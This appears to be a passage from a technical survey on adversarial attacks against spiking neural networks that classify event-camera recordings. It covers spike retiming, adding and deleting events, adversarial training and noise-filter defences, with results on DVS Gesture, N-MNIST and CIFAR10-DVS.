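The example neuron again has a threshold of 1, a leak factor of 0.5 and input events of weight 0.6. It now runs for six steps, with events at steps 1, 2, 4 and 5.

| Change | Input over six steps | Total input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 1 0 1 1 0 | 4 | Fires at step 5 |
| Lower every value by 8/255, but not below 0 | 0.97 0.97 0 0.97 0.97 0 | 3.87 | Silent |
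| Add an event at step 3 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 5 | Fires at step 3 |
| Delete the event at step 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 3 | Silent |
| Move an event from step 5 to step 6 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 4 | Silent |
| Move an event from step 4 to step 3 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 4 | Fires at step 3 |

The pixel-wise change silences the neuron, but only by using events of size 0.97, and rounding these to whole events restores the original train. A pixel-wise limit must be at least 1 for the attacker to add or remove even one event, but that limit also lets the attacker flip every entry and replace the recording with any other. Grids of event counts have the same problem, because counts change by whole numbers.

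The two retimed trains still contain four events, so they pass any check on how many events each pixel sends during the recording. A check on how many events the whole sensor sends at each step might catch the attack, because moving an event lowers the count at one step and raises it at another. Yu and colleagues write that retiming leaves frame-wise rates unchanged, but this is true only if the moves into and out of each step cancel. In their experiments, positive events tended to move later and negative ones earlier, and counting each polarity separately might reveal this shift.

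### Pixel-wise tests on event frames

Results under the pixel-wise limit still show how much a score depends on the surrogate gradient. Wang and colleagues included CIFAR10-DVS in their re-test of four training methods, using a nine-layer VGG network with eight time steps and a limit of 8/255. The arrows lead from the surrogate used in training to the adaptive one. As before, the robust accuracies are based on the assumption that the success rates count every wrong answer in the test set.

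| Training | No attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 79.7% | 35.4% → 49.1% | 64.6% → 50.9% |
| RAT | 82.5% | 34.3% → 44.6% | 65.7% → 55.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 79.4% | 35.6% → 43.6% | 64.4% → 56.4% |
| TRADES | 76.6% | 33.9% → 36.8% | 66.1% → 63.2% |

When the attack used the training surrogate, the four methods scored within two percentage points of each other, and the gradient penalty did slightly worse than plain adversarial training. With the adaptive surrogate, the scores were spread over 12 points, and plain adversarial training came last. A weak attack can therefore hide differences between defences as well as inflate their scores. All four networks kept more than half their accuracy, but only against changes of 0.03, which are tiny compared with a whole event.

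Event data also let an attacker perturb each time step differently. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel's value is +0.5 at step 1 and −0.4 at step 2. An attack that averages the gradient over time gets +0.05 and raises the value at both steps, which increases the loss by 0.1 per unit of change. An attack that follows each step's own gradient raises the value at step 1 and lowers it at step 2, which increases the loss by 0.9 per unit.

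Xu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on temporal granularity, built an attack on this principle. It outperformed standard PGD by up to 5% on CIFAR10-DVS. They also measure how sensitive the network is at each step. If $\epsilon$ is a small change to the input $s_t$ at step $t$, the resulting change in the output probabilities $f(y_t \mid s_t)$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

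$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top S_t\,\epsilon, \qquad S_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{s_t} \log f(y_t \mid s_t)\;\nabla_{s_t} \log f(y_t \mid s_t)^\top\big].$$

Their regulariser penalises this sensitivity at every step. The formula suits small changes to one step at a time, but moving an event changes two steps by a full unit each. The formula also leaves out any effect that the membrane potential carries from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty on still CIFAR-10 images, and the highest accuracy under PGD was 4.25%, at a setting that gave 90.9% without an attack.

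Working timestep by timestep can also make attacks faster. *Timestep-Compressed Attack on Spiking Neural Networks through Timestep-Level Backpropagation* (2025) reports cutting attack time by up to 57% on still images and CIFAR10-DVS, with similar success rates. Faster attacks would make adversarial training on event data more practical.

### Adding and deleting events

A gradient attack on a binary grid has to turn real-valued gradients into whole events. *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient* (2020) describes this mismatch and reports that the input gradient is sometimes zero everywhere, which stops the attack. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* finds ordinary gradient attacks ineffective on binary event frames and introduces a sparse attack that adds and removes individual events.

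An attacker needs access to the grid to change it, but someone outside the device may be able to influence only the raw events. They may also not know how many time steps the network uses. Du, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, therefore alter the raw stream and randomly vary the number of time steps while searching for adversarial changes. They add penalties to keep the changes sparse and the result similar to a real recording. Their attack succeeded more often than earlier ones on four event data sets.

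In *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, Lee and Myung (2021) attacked conventional networks by altering raw events from N-Caltech101, an event-camera version of a photograph collection. The networks read the events as grids that keep some information about event times within each bin, so the attack can compute a gradient for each event's time and shift the event accordingly. To choose where to add events, the attack places dummy events at time zero, where the network ignores them, and uses their gradients to find which would raise the loss most if they became real events.

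On a network with ten time bins, shifting events by up to a tenth of the recording's length succeeded 95.5% of the time, adding events succeeded 14.7% of the time, and doing both succeeded 95.9% of the time. Recordings altered to fool this network worked against a single-bin network only 0.7% of the time, because most shifts between narrow bins have no effect within a wide one. However, the single-bin network was no more robust to an attack aimed at it, which succeeded 96.0% of the time with shifts of up to a fifth of the recording's length.

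### Retiming under three budgets

Yu and colleagues studied retiming on its own in their February 2026 paper. Two spikes from the same pixel and polarity can't share a time bin. In the train 1 1 0 1 1 0, for example, the spike at step 4 can move to step 3, but it can't move to step 5 until the spike there has moved.

The attacker's budget limits the largest shift, the total shift or the number of moved spikes. If the attacker moves the spikes at steps 4 and 5 to steps 3 and 6, the largest shift is 1, the total shift is 2 and two spikes move. If the attacker moves the spike at step 1 to step 6, the largest and total shifts are both 5, but only one spike moves. On a grid of event counts, all the events in a bin move together and count as one move, so the same budget can retime many more events.

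The search assigns each spike a probability for every bin it could move to. In each iteration, it ranks the possible moves by probability and makes them in that order, skipping any that would put two spikes in one bin or exceed the budget. The network therefore always receives a valid spike train. The search then updates the probabilities using the gradient from a smooth version of the train, in which each spike is spread over several bins according to its probabilities.

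The experiments used ten time bins and attacked only recordings that the network already classified correctly: all of those in the 288-recording DVS Gesture test set, 1,000 from N-MNIST and 100 from CIFAR10-DVS. The table gives attack success rates for a VGG network on binary grids, with the budget before each rate.

| Data | Every spike may shift by one bin | Limit on total shift | Limit on moved spikes |
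|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 98.9% | 500: 26.4%; 750: 65.5%; 1,000: 94.7% | 200: 18.3%; 300: 81.8%; 400: 99.8% |
| DVS Gesture | 96.4% | 2,000: 53.3%; 4,000: 89.8%; 8,000: 98.5% | 1,000: 55.8%; 2,000: 87.2%; 4,000: 98.9% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% | 2,000: 47%; 4,000: 72%; 8,000: 98% | 1,000: 25%; 2,000: 46%; 4,000: 73% |

At the largest budgets, an attack can move up to 14.2% of the spikes in an N-MNIST recording, 2.45% in DVS Gesture and 3.84% in CIFAR10-DVS. On DVS Gesture, moving 2,000 spikes, about 1.2% of the total, fooled a spiking transformer 90.9% of the time.

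Yu and colleagues compare retiming to the timing noise of real sensors, but with ten bins, a one-bin shift moves a spike by a tenth of the recording. Event cameras record times in microseconds, so ordinary noise would move only events close to a bin boundary into a different bin. On DVS Gesture, a one-bin shift still succeeded 93.8% of the time with twenty bins. With forty, the success rate fell from 98.5% to 29.1% for a total shift budget of 8,000, and from 98.9% to 13.3% for a budget of 4,000 moved spikes. This drop doesn't show that finer bins make a network robust, because a finer grid has more occupied entries, so the same budget covers a smaller share of them.

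Networks that read event counts were harder to fool than those that read binary grids. On DVS Gesture, attack success rates against the VGG network fell to 65.9% for one-bin shifts, 55.0% for a total shift of 8,000 and 67.4% for 4,000 moves. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on binary grids relies on whether a bin contains any event, so moving a single event can switch a feature on or off. Counts usually change more gradually from bin to bin. On CIFAR10-DVS, however, counts gave almost no protection when every spike could move, and one-bin shifts still fooled the count-based networks at least 98% of the time.

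Retiming attacks also work without access to the target network, though less well. Yu and colleagues made one-bin shifts to fool the VGG network on DVS Gesture, then tested the shifted inputs on a ResNet-18. The attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time on binary grids and 32.2% on count grids.

### Retiming compared with adding and deleting

Yu and colleagues also compared their attack with the sparse attack that adds and deletes events, and found retiming competitive even though it has fewer options. They gave both attacks the same number of changes, but moving an event changes two entries of the grid, while adding or deleting one changes a single entry. Matching the number of changed entries would mean comparing 2,000 moves with 4,000 additions or deletions.

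| Data and network | 2,000 moves | 4,000 additions and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| DVS Gesture, VGG | 87.2% | 85.0% |
| DVS Gesture, ResNet-18 | 67.9% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, ResNet-18 | 42.0% | 100% |

On this basis, adding and deleting was much stronger on both ResNets. A perfect add-and-delete attack could never do worse than retiming, because any 2,000 moves amount to at most 4,000 additions and deletions. The VGG result therefore means that the sparse attack missed some harmful changes. Retiming matters mainly because it preserves counts, not because it needs fewer changes.

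Vulnerability to retiming isn't specific to spiking networks. In one experiment on N-MNIST, Yu and colleagues optimised a retiming attack jointly over three spiking networks and three conventional ones. The results were mixed, though they conclude that retiming works better against spiking networks. On binary grids, a total shift of 500 fooled the conventional networks 93% to 97% of the time and the spiking ones only 28% to 51%. When the attack had to satisfy all three kinds of budget at once, two of the three conventional networks were more robust than their spiking counterparts.

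Precise timing can also help a defender. In 2023 experiments with several types of attack, spiking networks gained more robustness when exact spike times carried information at both the input and the output. The results don't show how such networks would respond to retiming, which alters that information directly. Seong and colleagues used exact checks to prove that some networks with time-to-first-spike encoding withstand retiming, but only for a total shift of one or two steps.

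### Training on altered event streams

The most direct defence is to train on retimed recordings. Yu and colleagues did this with the VGG network on DVS Gesture and compared it with training on recordings changed in other ways. They report the attack success rate among recordings that each network classified correctly before the attack. This favours a network that already misclassifies fragile recordings, which the rate leaves out, so the table shows the rates converted to accuracy over all 288 test recordings. All the networks take event counts as input.

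| Training | No attack | One-bin shifts | Total shift of 2,000 | Total shift of 8,000 | 4,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 32.3% | 80.9% | 42.7% | 30.9% |
| Changed values, up to 0.4 each | 71.9% | 36.8% | 61.1% | 42.7% | 45.1% |
| Flipped entries | 77.8% | 35.1% | 69.4% | 44.1% | 47.2% |
| Retiming, 4,000 moves | 72.2% | 41.0% | 67.0% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Retiming, total shift of 8,000 | 68.8% | 40.6% | 64.6% | 54.5% | 55.6% |

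Training on one kind of change gave partial protection against another. Training on flipped entries raised accuracy under 4,000 moves by 16 percentage points, about two thirds of the best gain from training on retimed spikes. But it barely helped against a total shift of 8,000, and training on changed values didn't help there at all. Training on retimed spikes with a limit on total shift also protected against attacks with a limit on the number of moved spikes, and vice versa.

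Every adversarial training method made the network less accurate under small attacks. With a total shift of 2,000, the ordinary network classified 80.9% of recordings correctly, more than any adversarially trained one. Training on retimed recordings lowered accuracy on unattacked recordings by more than 20 points, so it is worthwhile only if strong attacks are likely.

The search also doesn't always find the worst retiming. The network in the last row had 40.6% accuracy when spikes could shift by one bin and 43.4% when they could shift by three. A three-bin limit allows every one-bin shift, so the network's true worst-case accuracy under that limit can't be higher than 40.6%. Because the search can miss the worst retiming, all the accuracies in the table are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

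On binary grids, adversarial training mostly failed. Training on one-bin shifts reduced clean accuracy from 95.1% to 22.9%, and accuracy under the same kind of attack was 9.7%, close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven gestures. TRADES gave a better balance, with 53.5% clean accuracy and about 14% under one-bin shifts in one setting. Combining all three budgets in training didn't help, and on count grids it cut clean accuracy to 37.5% or less.

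Lee and Myung had more success with a conventional network with five time bins. Training it for five more epochs on altered events raised accuracy under shifts from 3.0% to 52.8%, and under shifts combined with added events from 0% to 22.9%. Accuracy on unaltered recordings fell only from 85.0% to 80.7%. However, their shifting attack took three gradient steps, and an attack with more steps would probably lower these scores.

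No one seems to have published the reverse of Yu and colleagues' comparison, which would test networks trained on retimed recordings against added and deleted events. Retiming leaves the number of events per pixel unchanged, so this training probably does little to make networks robust to changes in that number.

### Penalties that have not faced retiming

No one seems to have tested the penalties on weights, gradients or membrane potentials against a retiming attack. The closest is a test of threshold guarding under an attack on raw events. The results for sparse gradients on CIFAR10-DVS, like those in the re-test by Wang and colleagues, are for attacks that make small changes to frame values. TRADES is the only regularised method tested in both settings, but the networks and data sets differed.

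There is little reason to assume that protection against changed values carries over to moved events. RAT limits how much a layer amplifies the distance between two spike trains. Moving 4,000 events adds 8,000 to the squared distance between the inputs, so even a layer that doesn't amplify the distance could pass on a very large disturbance.

A stronger leak might even reduce robustness. It makes a disturbance to the membrane potential fade sooner, but it also makes the neuron depend more on events arriving close together. In the example at the start of this section, moving the last event by one step silenced the neuron because the potential from earlier events had leaked away. With no leak and a threshold of 2, the same neuron fires exactly once with either train, at step 5 for the original and step 6 for the altered one, though a later layer may be sensitive to this delay. This argument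 is an inference from the update rule, and an experiment that varied the leak under a retiming attack could test it.

### Noise filters

A filter can be added without retraining the network, and event cameras already use filters to remove sensor noise. *R-SNN* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) tested one as a defence. The filter keeps an event only if a nearby pixel recorded another event shortly before. A moving edge triggers many neighbouring pixels in quick succession, whereas noise tends to produce isolated events. Two settings control how near and how recent the other event must be.

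Without the filter, the attack reduced accuracy to 15.2% on DVS Gesture and 4% on N-MNIST. With the best settings, the filter raised accuracy to 91.7% and 94%, respectively. A filter that accepted much older neighbouring events let most of the attack through, and accuracy on DVS Gesture was only 48%. Accuracy was essentially the same when the attacker knew about the filter and treated it as part of the network.

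The last result is weaker evidence than it appears. The filter either keeps an event or deletes it, so it has no useful derivative, and Marchisio and colleagues conclude that their gradient-based attack couldn't learn how the filter works. This is gradient masking, which a different attack could avoid. For example, an attacker could add two events at neighbouring pixels in quick succession. The filter would delete the first if it had no recent neighbour, but keep the second. The original attack also gained almost nothing after its first iteration. The filter settings were judged by their accuracy under this same attack.

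Yu and colleagues tested three simpler filters against retiming on binary DVS Gesture grids. One deletes events at pixels that fired recently, another averages each pixel over time, and the third averages neighbouring pixels. Each takes effect at random with a chosen probability.

| Filter and probability | No attack | Retiming success, 4,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 98.5% |
| Delete repeated events, 0.2 | 49.0% | 87.2% |
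| Average over time, 0.1 | 84.0% | 97.1% |
| Average over time, 1 | 56.3% | 68.5% |
| Average neighbouring pixels, 0.1 | 71.5% | 96.1% |
| Average neighbouring pixels, 1 | 22.9% | 3.0% |

Only the strongest spatial averaging stopped the attack, and it also ruined the classifier's accuracy. The networks had not been trained on filtered data, which probably made the loss worse. Retraining them with the filter in place would make the test fairer.

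The filters appeared to work much better against the attack that adds and deletes events. Averaging over time with a probability of 0.1 cut its success rate from 100% to 35.5%. But this filter leaves about 90% of recordings unchanged, so it can't have undone most of the successful attacks. The random filtering more likely disrupted the search for harmful changes, which an attacker could avoid by running the search without the filter.

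Marchisio and colleagues' neighbour filter might do better against retiming than these three. Yu and colleagues observed that many of the moved spikes were in the background, away from the hands and arms. A neighbour filter is most likely to delete isolated background events, whether or not an attacker has moved them. A network retrained on filtered recordings would depend less on such events, but an attacker could respond by moving events along the edges of the gesture, where each one has neighbours.
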